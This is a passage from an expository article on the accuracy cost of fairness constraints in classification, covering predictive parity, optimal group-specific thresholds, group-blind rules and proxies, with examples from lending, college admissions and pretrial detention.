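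A change to the example produces such a case. Suppose the bank gains $700 on a good loan and loses $300 on a bad one, so it breaks even at 0.3, and group B has 10,000 people with the same spread of scores as before. At the best single cutoff, the PPV is 62.5% in group A and 53.3% in group B. Group A's base rate is 54%, so even lending to everyone in group A would leave its PPV above group B's. Raising group B's cutoff would close the gap, but the bank would lose many profitable loans because the group is so large. The bank earns more if it keeps group B's cutoff and lends to everyone in group A except 25 of the 300 people who score 0.8. This earns about $1.63 million, compared with $1.61 million if it lends to all of group A and raises group B's cutoff just enough to equalise the PPVs. The bank then lends to all 200 people in group A who score 0.2 while refusing some of that group's safest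 borrowers.

Baumann and colleagues obtained the same result in a simulation with the same break-even point. One group had 20,000 people and a base rate of 39%, and the other had 2,000 people and a base rate of 60%. The best rule accepted people in the larger group who scored above 0.37 and people in the smaller group who scored *below* 0.84. When the groups were the same size, the best rule accepted people who scored above a cutoff in both groups, with cutoffs of 0.44 and 0.08.

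*Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives a condition that rules this out. If every group's PPV at the best single cutoff is at least as high as the highest base rate among the groups, every best rule under predictive parity accepts the highest scorers in each group. The original example meets this condition, since its lowest PPV is 66.7% and its highest base rate is 54%. The condition always holds if no group's base rate exceeds c, so the problem is unlikely to arise for a cautious lender or a selective college.

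Zeng and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, no best rule accepts the highest scorers in every group, provided that the group with the low PPV makes up a large enough share of the population and some of its members have scores in a certain range above c. Their algorithm checks the condition before it sets any thresholds, and they recommend a different measure of fairness if the condition fails. Their advice seems right, because the failure is a sign that predictive parity would require a bank to make its loans to a strong group riskier. The bank could still achieve parity with ordinary thresholds if it accepted a lower profit.

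### Equalising both predictive values

The stricter version of predictive parity, called sufficiency, also requires the groups to have the same false omission rate (FOR), the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. Canetti and colleagues show that for some calibrated scores, no pair of thresholds can achieve sufficiency, even if a lottery decides among applicants who score exactly at the cutoff.

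Benger and Ligett explain why with an identity. Every member of a group is either accepted or rejected, so

base rate = acceptance rate × PPV + (1 − acceptance rate) × FOR.

Once the bank has chosen a common PPV and a common FOR, the identity fixes each group's acceptance rate. A threshold that produces this rate will usually make the PPV too high in one of the groups. The bank can correct this only by making its decisions in that group less accurate. Benger and Ligett do so by applying the threshold most of the time and accepting people at random the rest of the time.

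In the original example, the most accurate such rule has a PPV of 66.7% and an FOR of 28.6%. Group B reaches these values with its ordinary cutoff of 0.5. To match them, group A needs an acceptance rate of 66.75%, but a threshold with that rate would give a slightly too high PPV of 67.0%. So the bank ignores the score for about 2.3% of applicants in group A and accepts or refuses them at random. On average, it refuses about two of the 300 people who score 0.8 and accepts about three of the 200 who score 0.2. The rule's overall accuracy is 69.1%.

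The distortion here is small, but some is almost unavoidable. Baumann and colleagues prove that, for continuous scores, the best rule under sufficiency passes over some higher-scored people in every group but one, unless thresholds that equalise the PPV happen to equalise the FOR as well. Benger and Ligett calculated the most accurate rule for COMPAS. It labelled Black defendants high risk at a score of 5 or more, but no threshold could produce its labels for white defendants. With more groups, there are fewer combinations of PPV and FOR that the bank can achieve in all of them, and there may be none.

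### Leaving some cases undecided

Some researchers avoid these problems by letting the classifier leave some cases undecided. In *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*, Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021) estimated risk scores from COMPAS data and applied one cutoff to them, aiming for 25% of the people labelled as future reoffenders to be labelled wrongly. The overall rate was close to 25%, but the rates within racial groups were not. Their own method sets uncertain cases aside for further review and keeps the error rate among the people it labels at or below the target in each group.

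Canetti and colleagues go further and equalise all four of TPR, FPR, PPV and FOR among the people who get a decision. One way is to set people aside until those remaining in both groups have the same distribution of scores, so that any single cutoff gives both groups the same four rates. For groups A and B, the bank would have to set aside 300 people from each. The remaining 700 in each group would have the same base rate, 45.7%, so the impossibility theorems would no longer apply to them.

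They would still apply to the process as a whole, including whatever happens to the other 600 people. The 300 from group A are strong applicants, 200 scoring 0.8 and 100 scoring 0.6, while the 300 from group B are weak ones, 200 scoring 0.2 and 100 scoring 0.4. Whoever reviews them will have to decide whether to treat both groups by the same standard.

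## Why does no other rule reach parity at a lower cost?

If a bank knows every applicant's true probability of repayment, no other way of reaching parity can beat a separate threshold for each group. The alternatives include retraining the model, giving some applicants bonus points, and looking beyond the score at other details in their files. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved the result for demographic parity and for equal false positive rates, and a similar argument works for equal true positive rates.

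### The theorem

The theorem compares all possible decision rules, including those that decide by lottery. If a rule gives an applicant a loan with probability d, and that applicant would repay with probability r, the expected yield is d(r − c), where c is the break-even probability of repayment. The bank wants the largest total yield over all applicants.

With no fairness constraint, the best rule is the single threshold c. The best rule that satisfies demographic parity lends to everyone above a threshold that depends only on their group. The best rule with equal false positive rates has the same form, but its thresholds are different. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also consider a weaker version of demographic parity, which compares only people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as their number of past convictions. The best rule then has a threshold for each combination of group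 and number of convictions.

The results also hold for a decision maker with a fixed number of places, such as a college. Each number of places corresponds to some value of c, so a rule that is best for that c is also the best way to fill the places.

### The exchange argument

The proof shows that any rule without a threshold in each group can be improved without losing parity. For demographic parity, suppose the bank lends to someone in group B with a score of 0.4 and refuses someone else in group B with a score of 0.8. If it swaps them, the acceptance rates stay the same, but its expected yield rises by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The bank can keep swapping until everyone it accepts in group B scores at least as high as everyone it refuses, and at that point it is using a threshold.

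The argument is harder for equal false positive rates, because swapping one applicant for another with a different score changes the expected number of bad loans. An applicant with a score of 0.4 adds 0.6 expected bad loans, and one with a score of 0.8 adds only 0.2. The bank can therefore replace ten loans at 0.4 with thirty at 0.8 without changing the group's false positive rate, since each set contains six expected bad loans. The expected number of good loans rises from four to 24, so the bank gains 20(1 − c).

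To keep true positive rates equal, the bank must not change the number of good loans it makes. Twenty loans with a 0.4 chance of repayment contain eight good ones on average, and so do ten loans with a 0.8 chance. If the bank replaces the twenty with the ten, it avoids ten bad loans and gains 10c.

The argument fails for predictive parity because swapping a weak applicant for a strong one raises the group's PPV. The bank then has to lower the PPV again by accepting weaker applicants or refusing stronger ones, so the best rule under predictive parity sometimes rejects the safest borrowers.

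Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that the probabilities are spread continuously between 0 and 1, so no sizeable group of people shares exactly the same value. Under that assumption, there is only one best rule, and it needs no lottery. The bank's applicants have only four different scores, so the bank may need a lottery among applicants with the same score, and several rules can be equally good.

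Some published methods for reaching parity do worse than the best thresholds. Feldman and colleagues proposed converting data to percentiles within each group and applying one cutoff to everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that this is optimal if the bank converts the probabilities, but not if it converts each attribute, such as income, separately.

### How far the thresholds move

The theorem gives the form of the best rule but not its thresholds. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban derived formulas for the thresholds in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024). For demographic parity, we can find the formula by asking when the bank would want to lend to slightly more people.

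Suppose the bank maximises accuracy and lends to the same share of each group, with thresholds r_A and r_B. If it accepts someone with score r instead of refusing them, the expected number of right decisions changes by r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1. Now the bank raises both acceptance rates by a tiny amount. The new borrowers score just below the thresholds, so the change in accuracy is proportional to

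p_A(2r_A − 1) + p_B(2r_B − 1),

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. At the best common acceptance rate, this sum is zero, because otherwise the bank could improve its accuracy by lending a little more or a little less. The gain in one group must exactly offset the loss in the other. If t is the size of that gain, then

r_A = 1/2 + t/(2p_A) and r_B = 1/2 − t/(2p_B).

In the example, each group is half of the population, and t = 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4. Each threshold equals a score that 300 people in its group share, so every common lending rate from 30% to 60% is equally accurate.

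The number t is also how much accuracy the bank loses for each percentage point of the gap it closes. If the bank were allowed a gap of one point, it could lend to another 1% of group A and gain t points of accuracy. Here t is 0.1, so closing the whole 30-point gap lowers accuracy by 3 points, from 70% to 67%.

The threshold moves further in the smaller group because each group's own share is in the denominator. If group A had 2,000 people and group B had 1,000, the thresholds would be 0.55 for A and 0.4 for B.

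For equal true positive rates, the correction depends on the score, because accepting someone with a score of r adds, on average, only r to the number of good borrowers accepted. Let p now be the share of the whole population that both belongs to the group and would repay. The threshold is p/(2p − t) for group A and p/(2p + t) for group B. For equal false positive rates, p is the share that belongs to the group and would not repay, and the thresholds are (p + t)/(2p + t) for group A and (p − t)/(2p − t) for group B.

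| Rate to equalise | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | t | Gap closed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 30 points | 3 points |
| True positive rate | 0.6 | 0.408 | 0.09 | 27.8 points | 2.5 points |
| False positive rate | 0.589 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 22.5 points | 2.2 points |

Small differences in these thresholds greatly change who gets a loan. Equalising true positive rates leaves group B's loans unchanged, because its members who score 0.4 are just below the threshold of 0.408. To equalise false positive rates, the bank instead keeps lending to everyone in group A who scores 0.6 and accepts about 225 people in group B who score 0.4.

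A lender that cares about profit starts from c instead of 1/2, so its thresholds for demographic parity are c + t/p and c − t/p. For the earlier lender with a single cutoff of 0.7, these are 0.8 and 0.6. Its profit falls from $40,000 to $20,000, whether it refuses 200 people in group A or accepts 200 more in group B.

### What makes parity expensive

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, traced the cost to the relation between two probabilities, the chance that a person would repay and the chance that they belong to a particular group. Let r be the first and m the second, both given what the bank knows. For demographic parity, measured as a difference in acceptance rates, the best rule lends when

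r − c > λ(m − k).

Here λ is the weight the bank puts on parity, and k is a constant that depends on how the measure weights the two groups. If the bank knows an applicant's group, m is either 1 or 0, so the right side takes only two values and the rule has two thresholds. For a group-blind rule, the correction varies from person to person.

The cost of parity comes only from people whose decision changes, and each of them adds the distance between their score r and the cutoff c. In the example, parity changes 300 decisions, and each adds 0.1. Averaged over 2,000 applicants, the cost is 0.015, and accuracy falls by twice that, or 3 percentage points.

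So parity causes little loss when few decisions have to change or when the people affected score close to the cutoff. Menon and Williamson describe this in terms of how closely the outcome aligns with group membership. If the people who score above c mostly belong to one group, the two are closely aligned and the loss is large. If people above c are as likely as people below c to belong to either group, the unconstrained rule already satisfies demographic parity. The earlier groups C and D meet this condition at a cutoff of 0.5, but not at 0.7.

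One of Menon and Williamson's illustrations varies how closely group membership aligns with repayment. Each person has a value x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. People with x above 0 would repay, and people with x above some number s belong to the first group. When s is 0, the first group consists of exactly the people who would repay, and any rule with demographic parity gets half of its decisions wrong. When s is 0.5, everyone in the first group would repay, but so would a third of the second group. The most accurate rule with parity then lends to a third of each group and gets one decision in six wrong. When s is 0.9, the error rate falls to 2.6%, partly because the first group is only 5% of the population.

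The middle case shows that the rule that reaches parity with the least loss can be very unattractive. The bank refuses two-thirds of the first group even though it knows that everyone in that group would repay.

### Approximate parity

Thresholds are still the best rule if the bank only has to keep the gap within some tolerance. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that their exchange does not change the false positive rates, so it can improve any rule that meets the tolerance. In the formulas above, a looser tolerance means a smaller t.

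Zeng and colleagues and Menon and Williamson both prove that the accuracy lost is a convex function of how much of the gap is closed, meaning that closing each further point loses at least as much accuracy as closing the one before. In the example, every point loses the same amount because everyone affected is equally far from the cutoff. When scores are smoothly spread, closing the first points loses almost no accuracy. If people are spread evenly over the scores near 0.5, raising a cutoff from 0.5 to 0.52 affects a fifth as many people as raising it to 0.6, and the average loss per person affected is also a fifth as large, so the total loss is 1/25 as large. Likewise, closing half of the gap loses about a quarter as much accuracy as closing all of it. A bank that insists on exact parity therefore loses the most accuracy in closing the last few points.

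The tolerance is also easy to change later. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) write the thresholds for demographic parity in terms of log-odds and describe how to find t by binary search. If a regulator tightens the tolerance, the bank can rerun the search without retraining its model.

### More than two groups

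The formula for demographic parity has the same form with several groups, but each group has its own t. Zeng and colleagues show that these values must add up to zero, so the bank cannot raise one group's threshold without lowering at least one other group's.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) deals with people who belong to several protected groups at once. A bank could require parity by race and parity by sex separately, or parity among all the combinations, such as Black women and white men. Exact parity among the combinations guarantees exact parity by race and by sex, but the reverse is not true. For example, if the four combinations were equally large, a bank that accepted all white women, all Black men and nobody else would accept half of each race and half of each sex.

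Yang and colleagues show that the best rule for parity among combinations of traits has one threshold for each combination. Two traits with two values each need only four thresholds, but ten such traits would need 1,024, and the bank would have very few applicants from which to estimate some of them. Parity on each trait separately is a weaker requirement. For demographic parity of this kind, a person's threshold is c plus one correction for their race and another for their sex.

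Yang and colleagues also allow the bank to state its tolerance as a ratio, for example by requiring each group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the overall rate. The best rule still has one threshold per combination. They extend the result to equal accuracy, which earlier work on the best rules had not covered.

### When the probabilities are only estimates

All of these results assume that the bank knows each applicant's true probability of repaying. Hardt and colleagues show that the bank then loses nothing by using only that probability and the applicant's group, for any criterion based only on groups, outcomes and decisions, including equalized odds. Two people in the same group with the same true probability may differ in income or past debts, but those differences don't help predict whether they will repay. If a rule gives them different chances of a loan, the bank could give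 both the average chance instead without changing the rule's accuracy or any of the group rates.

Real scores are only estimates, and Hardt and colleagues bound the loss that errors in them can add. For each group, and separately for people who would and would not repay, they compare the share who score above a cutoff with the share whose true probability is above it. Let d be the largest difference at any cutoff. If the loss from a decision lies between 0 and 1, the best equalized-odds rule based on the estimated score has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above that of the best possible one. A difference of one percentage point adds at most 2.8 points. The bound is not useful for a poor score, because once d exceeds about 35 points the bound is greater than 1, and the loss can never be that large.

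*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives cases where correcting a trained model produces very poor results. In a version with round numbers, half of all applicants would repay. Group membership correctly predicts repayment for 90% of people, so 90% of one group would repay and 10% of the other. A second fact, such as driving record, correctly predicts repayment for 80% of people and is unrelated to group among people with the same outcome.

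A bank that trains a yes-or-no classifier for accuracy will use group membership alone and get 90% of its decisions right. Because this classifier gives everyone in a group the same answer, the bank can then satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, and half of its decisions will be wrong. If it had used the driving record alone, it would have satisfied equalized odds and been right 80% of the time.

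This is consistent with Hardt and colleagues, because the classifier discarded the probabilities. In the group where most people repay, the true probability of repayment is 97% for people with a good driving record and 69% for the rest. In the other group, the figures are 31% and 3%. Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would accept exactly the people with good records and get 80% of decisions right. It is therefore better to correct the score than the final decisions.

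Woodworth and colleagues give a second counterexample in which even that advice fails. Suppose the bank trains a score using a model restricted to a single input. The best such model again uses group membership and ignores the driving record, so no choice of thresholds can recover the information in that record. Every practical model has some restriction of this kind, but few are this severe, and few groups differ as much as 90% and 10%.

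Sakata and Fukuchi think the problem probably extends beyond equalized odds, and the first counterexample supports them. If the bank wants demographic parity, correcting the yes-or-no classifier still leaves it right half the time, while thresholds on the true probabilities would make it right 57% of the time. This 7-point loss is smaller than the loss under equalized odds.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a bank should include the fairness constraint in training and then use fresh data to correct the remaining gap. They also warn that nobody can verify exact parity from a sample. In a sample of 2,000 people like those in groups A and B, the estimated gap in true positive rates has a standard error of about three percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

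Sakata and Fukuchi instead train the model so that thresholds applied later will work well at any tolerance the bank chooses. In their experiments, this consistently gave better trade-offs than ordinary post-processing and was competitive with methods that retrain the model for each tolerance. The counterexamples prove that correcting an ordinary score can be far from optimal, but not that it usually is. Cruz and Hardt have since run a large empirical test of whether it usually is.

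## Can parity be reached without using group membership in the decision?

A bank with separate thresholds has to know each applicant's group, and some of the people it rejects would have got a loan if they had belonged to the other group. Many designers would prefer a group-blind rule, which does not take group membership as an input. Two applicants with identical files then have the same chance of a loan, which looks like equal treatment and may be legally safer. Separate thresholds may also be impractical, because a decision maker may not know people's groups at all, as Divol and Gaucher (2024) point out in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*. According to Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lenders rarely know them and often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses when they check their models for bias.

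Some people also defend ignoring group membership on principle. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe the argument that a just society would be race-blind, so we should end policies that take account of race. They side with the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who objects that ignoring race may not bring about such a society when people have long been treated differently because of their race.

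Leaving group membership out of the data does not ensure parity, since the bank's single threshold already ignores group membership and does not produce it. Designers therefore often use group membership to train a model but not to make decisions with it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes. Some of them change the labels of training examples from the disadvantaged group, and others penalise the model if its predictions are correlated with group membership.

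### What the bank loses

Suppose the bank sees applicants' scores but not whether they belong to group A or group B. Three-quarters of the people who score 0.8 belong to group A, and 60% of those who score 0.4 belong to group B. To close the gap in acceptance rates, the bank has to reject some high scorers and accept lower scorers instead. Under the most accurate rule that achieves demographic parity, it lends to everyone who scores 0.4, a random half of those who score 0.8, and nobody else. It then accepts 35% of each group, but only 54% of its decisions are right, compared with 67% with separate thresholds and 53% if it refuses everybody. If a higher score must never reduce an applicant's chance of a loan, the bank can reach parity only by giving everyone the same chance.

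Now suppose the bank also knows whether each applicant lives in the north or the south of the city. In group A 80% live in the north, and in group B 80% live in the south. Within each group, address is unrelated to scores and repayment. One of the most accurate rules that reach parity using only score and address starts from the single cutoff of 0.5, then refuses the 280 northerners who score 0.6 and accepts half of the 280 southerners who score 0.4. It accepts 38% of each group, and 65.8% of its decisions are right.

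The bank has recovered most of the lost accuracy by using addresses to guess people's groups, but some of its guesses are wrong. Forty members of group B lose loans because they live in the north, while about 20 members of group A who score only 0.4 get loans because they live in the south. With separate thresholds, the bank could avoid taking loans away from anyone in group B and still get 67% of decisions right. A group-blind bank can't tell who belongs to group B, so to protect them it would have to keep every loan it makes at the 0.5 cutoff. To reach parity, it would then need to accept all the southerners who score 0.4 and about 130 who score 0.2, and accuracy would fall to 63.3%.

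The address here is a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership. If the features together reveal everyone's group exactly, group membership is redundantly encoded, and the bank can reproduce separate thresholds without recording it. In that case, Lipton and colleagues write, any rule f(x, z) that depends on a person's file x and group z can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), where g(x) is the group inferred from the file. They argue that the rewritten rule should be no less legally suspect than the original.

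### Hair length and university admissions

Lipton and colleagues adapt the proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues to show that a group-blind rule is never more accurate than separate thresholds that accept the same share of each group, and matches their accuracy only if it makes the same decisions.

Lipton and colleagues illustrate the effect on individuals with simulated hiring data for 2,000 people. Employers in the simulation had hired on work experience alone, and an applicant's chance of being hired passed 50% at about ten years. Women averaged five years of experience and men averaged 11. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. Lipton's team then trained a classifier using a method from Zafar and colleagues that reduces the correlation between predictions and the protected trait. The classifier raised the women's hiring rate to 105% of the men's by favouring long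 hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom employers would previously have hired, and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience to have been hired before.

Few employers would knowingly use hair length, so Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate. To simulate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The other information in the files, such as country and academic interests, predicted sex poorly. A model trained on it could distinguish a randomly chosen woman from a randomly chosen man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, of the 43 applicants whom the group-blind method newly rejected, five were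 women whose files resembled those of men. Many of the newly admitted students were men whose files resembled those of women.

Without any constraint, the women's acceptance rate was 71.4% of the men's. The group-blind method could raise this ratio to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds did little better at the same accuracy, reaching 78.3%, but they could raise the ratio to about 100% with a further drop in accuracy of less than 1%.

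Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table gives the protected group's acceptance rate as a percentage of the other group's. They defined the groups by sex in the Income and Credit datasets and by marital status in the other three.

| Data | Outcome predicted | No constraint | Group-blind method | Separate thresholds at the group-blind method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
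| Income | Earns over $50,000 | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Marketing | Subscribes | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit | Defaults | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee | Leaves the job | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer | Stops being a customer | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

In the Income data, the group-blind method made the ratio slightly worse than it was with no constraint. In the Credit data, it also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. Lipton and colleagues explain that the method relies on an approximation and does not guarantee accuracy. The table's results therefore reflect both the effect of ignoring group membership and the faults of this particular method. A better group-blind method might do much better than 29% on the Income data, although by the theorem it could not beat group-specific thresholds.

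Newer methods may also treat people within a group less evenly. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) compares several methods that impose fairness during training, including the one from Zafar and colleagues. Only one, CNACR, made treatment within groups more even than an ordinary classifier did, by between 2.6% and about 11%.

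### The best group-blind rule also guesses

The best possible group-blind rule still depends on estimates of group membership. Under Menon and Williamson's rule for demographic parity, a person's threshold is c + λ(m − k), where m is the probability that they belong to a particular group. Yang and colleagues show that with several protected traits, the correction to the threshold is a weighted sum of the person's probabilities of belonging to each group.

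For the bank that knows addresses, λ is 0.28 and k is 0.5. A northerner who scores 0.6 has an 86% chance of belonging to group A, so their personal cutoff is 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.36, or 0.6. A southerner who scores 0.4 has a 14% chance, so their cutoff is 0.4. Applicants of both kinds score exactly at their cutoffs, which is why the bank can accept some of them and refuse others.

Divol and Gaucher prove a similar result for predictions of amounts, such as salaries. With two groups, the best group-blind prediction under demographic parity depends only on the best unconstrained prediction and an estimate of the person's group. In general, it does not preserve the original ranking of people within a group. They also show that the best group-blind classifier can behave oddly when the penalty for mistakes changes. For example, a bank might refuse someone when lending generously and accept the same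 person when it becomes more cautious.

Lipton and colleagues warn that these methods give designers a reason to add features that predict group membership, even if those features do not predict the outcome. By contrast, according to Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, lenders worried about disparate treatment look for such proxies and typically remove them, because postcodes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as a protected trait. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables.

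Sharma proposes a test that looks for any range of a feature's values in which members of a group are unusually common. The feature counts as a proxy if their share in that range reaches

T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the population and B is the strength of evidence that the lender chooses to require. If B is 19, the range must be 19 times as common among members of the group as among other people. The threshold T is then 95% for a group that makes up half the population but only 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would miss most proxies for small groups.

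Lenders can also adjust a proxy instead of deleting it. For example, a lender could cap the recorded length of applicants' credit histories so that it no longer reveals who is old but still helps to predict repayment. Sharma's method learns such adjustments using group data but applies them without it. It limits what each feature reveals on its own, but several features together may still reveal the group. If that information were removed too, a group-blind parity method would have little information with which to reach parity, like the bank that saw only scores.

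*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a test of the whole model. A second classifier predicts people's groups from explanations of the model's decisions, and the model fails if those predictions are better than chance. This standard is very strict. If incomes differ between groups, an explanation that mentions the effect of income will often help predict the group, so many ordinary credit models would probably fail.

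If group data are missing even during training, designers can let an algorithm find its own groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proves that a method of this kind can do at least as well as one that uses the real groups, but the proof assumes the algorithm can find a grouping whose data match those of the real groups.

### Colour-blind affirmative action

Economists had already studied this problem in college admissions. *Does Banning Affirmative Action Lower College Student Quality?* (Chan and Eyster, 2003) models a college that wants both able students and a diverse class. If the college can consider race, it admits the best-qualified candidates from each group. If it cannot, it generally does best by choosing partly at random, so it no longer selects the best candidates from either group. The bank that saw only scores had to hold a lottery for the same reason. In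 the model, a ban on affirmative action always reduces diversity and may also lower the average quality of the students.

A real college, however, has more than one score for each applicant, and it can put more weight on traits that are common in the group it wants to admit (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2006, *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*). For example, if two racial groups differ greatly in test scores but little in extracurricular activities, the college can increase diversity by giving more weight to activities. It will then turn away some students with high test scores who would have done better than some of those it admits. Using data from seven elite colleges, Fryer and colleagues estimated that switching from race-conscious to colour-blind affirmative action would worsen a college's selection of students about as much as ignoring standardised test scores. Their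 data covered only enrolled students, not rejected applicants.

They also argue that colour-blind policies weaken the incentive to study, because academic achievement does less to improve an applicant's chances. In their model, as a college's target approaches the minority group's share of the population, the proportion of students who make a high effort approaches zero. A race-conscious policy can meet the same target without this effect. The result is theoretical, and students in the model choose between only two levels of effort.

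### Chicago's neighbourhood tiers

Chicago's selective public high schools used racial quotas from 1980 to 2009 and then switched to a system based on neighbourhoods. The city ranks about 800 census tracts on six measures, including family income, home ownership and adults' education, and divides them into four tiers. Each school fills 30% of its places by score alone and reserves 17.5% for each tier. The score, out of 100, combines an entrance exam, a state test and school grades.

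Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, used applications from 2013–14 to compare this system with other policies at the two most selective schools, Walter Payton and Northside. The table gives results for Payton. Minority students are Black or Hispanic, and low-income students are those who qualify for free or reduced-price school lunches.

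| Admissions policy | Average score | Minority students | Low-income students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 99.1 | 21% | 15% |
| Neighbourhood tiers | 98.0 | 37% | 25% |
| 6.9 extra points for low income | 98.0 | 37% | 43% |
| 5 extra points for low income, 2.6 for minority status | 98.0 | 48% | 40% |
| 6.4 extra points for minority status | 98.0 | 53% | 28% |

At both schools, a policy that considered race could have produced the same racial diversity as the tiers while avoiding about three-quarters of the fall in average scores. The tier system rejects some high-scoring minority students from better-off neighbourhoods and admits much lower-scoring students from poorer ones. As a result, the score gap between minority students and their classmates is wider than it would be under a policy that considered race and admitted the same share of minority students.

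Part of this loss comes from the design of the tiers. Ellison and Pathak measure efficiency against a system that considers both race and individual income. By this measure, the tiers were 28% efficient at Payton and 22% efficient at Northside. Better use of social and economic data could raise these figures to 44% and 39%. More complex policies designed with machine learning added only a little, which suggests most of the remaining loss comes from the ban on using race.

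Group-blind rules do better if the aim is to help poor students. Extra points for low income would have given Payton the same average score and minority share as the tiers, and 43% of its students would have been from low-income families instead of 25%. A city that cares mainly about poverty could therefore do well without considering race, if it had reliable data on individual families. Chicago used neighbourhoods instead, partly because of doubts about the reliability of such data.

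Families can also respond to place-based rules by moving. After a federal court ordered Texas in 1996 to stop considering race in university admissions, the state guaranteed places at its public universities to students in the top 10% of their high school class. Ellison and Pathak cite evidence that some Texas students changed where they lived or studied as a result, but found such moves seemed rare in Chicago.

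## How much accuracy is lost on real data?

Published estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to nearly a third of a lender's profit. If the true probabilities are known, no rule that achieves parity can beat the best single threshold, but this result does not determine how large the loss will be. The size depends on the population, how researchers define the loss, and what baseline they compare it with.

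### Lending

Hardt and colleagues used the 2003 credit scores of 301,536 Americans, grouped as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, to estimate how much each constraint would cost a lender. They assumed that the lender breaks even where 82% of people do not default, so a bad loan loses about 4.6 times what a good one earns. For each constraint, they found the most profitable rule and compared its profit with the most the lender could earn with unrestricted thresholds.

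| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The single threshold earns slightly less than the maximum profit because the same credit score corresponded to different default rates in different groups. The most profitable rule therefore sets a separate threshold for each group, at the score where 82% of that group do not default. Switching from a single threshold to equal opportunity would lose a lender about 6.5% of its profit, and switching to demographic parity would lose it about 30%.

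The loss is far larger under equalized odds than under equal opportunity because the scores predicted default more accurately for white borrowers than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use this better information to turn away white applicants who would default. Equalized odds forbids this because white defaulters would then get loans less often than defaulters in other groups. The lender therefore lends more cautiously, which makes loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group.

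Demographic parity reduces accuracy the most. It also made it easier for Black borrowers who would repay to get a loan than for other reliable borrowers, whereas a single threshold made it much harder.

These percentages are a poor guide to what a particular lender would lose today. The data are more than 20 years old, and Hardt and colleagues chose their broad definition of default partly because a higher default rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds clearer.

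### Pretrial detention

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the loss in terms of violent crime. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, which the news organisation ProPublica had compiled for its investigation of COMPAS. They trained their own model, rather than using the COMPAS scores, to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. The model did not use race, and adding race did not make it more accurate.

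They imagined a court that detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk. With a single threshold, the court detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table shows what happens if the court closes these gaps and still detains 30% of defendants overall.

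| Constraint | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

Demographic parity changes the decision for about one defendant in ten. The court detains about 5% of all defendants who would otherwise have been released, and releases the same number of riskier ones. Violent crime rises roughly in proportion to the gap that the court closes, by about 0.4% per point. Removing a 22-point gap in detention rates raises it by 9%, and removing an 18-point gap in false positive rates raises it by 7%.

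For the weaker constraint in the last row, Corbett-Davies and colleagues considered only past convictions, grouped into four bands from none to five or more. The loss depends heavily on which facts are considered. If the court could also consider age and every other recorded fact, the constraint would no longer restrict its decisions and the loss would be zero.

The COMPAS data have serious flaws. They count arrests rather than crimes, and the police may arrest members of one group more readily. The sample selection may also have exaggerated the rate of reoffending. Someone arrested for a violent crime after three months was included, but someone who was not arrested was included only after spending two full years out of custody. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) refused to use the data, citing biased measurements and leakage, in which information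 about the outcome gets into the data used to predict it.

The sample is also small. Corbett-Davies and colleagues split the defendants at random 100 times, each time training their model on 70% of them and testing it on the rest, about 1,000 people. In each test, the estimate for demographic parity depends on about 50 people who would be newly detained and 50 others who would be released. Averaging the results removes some of the noise, but every split draws on the same 3,377 defendants, so a loss of 9% is a rough figure even for Broward County.

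### The same decisions can look cheap or expensive

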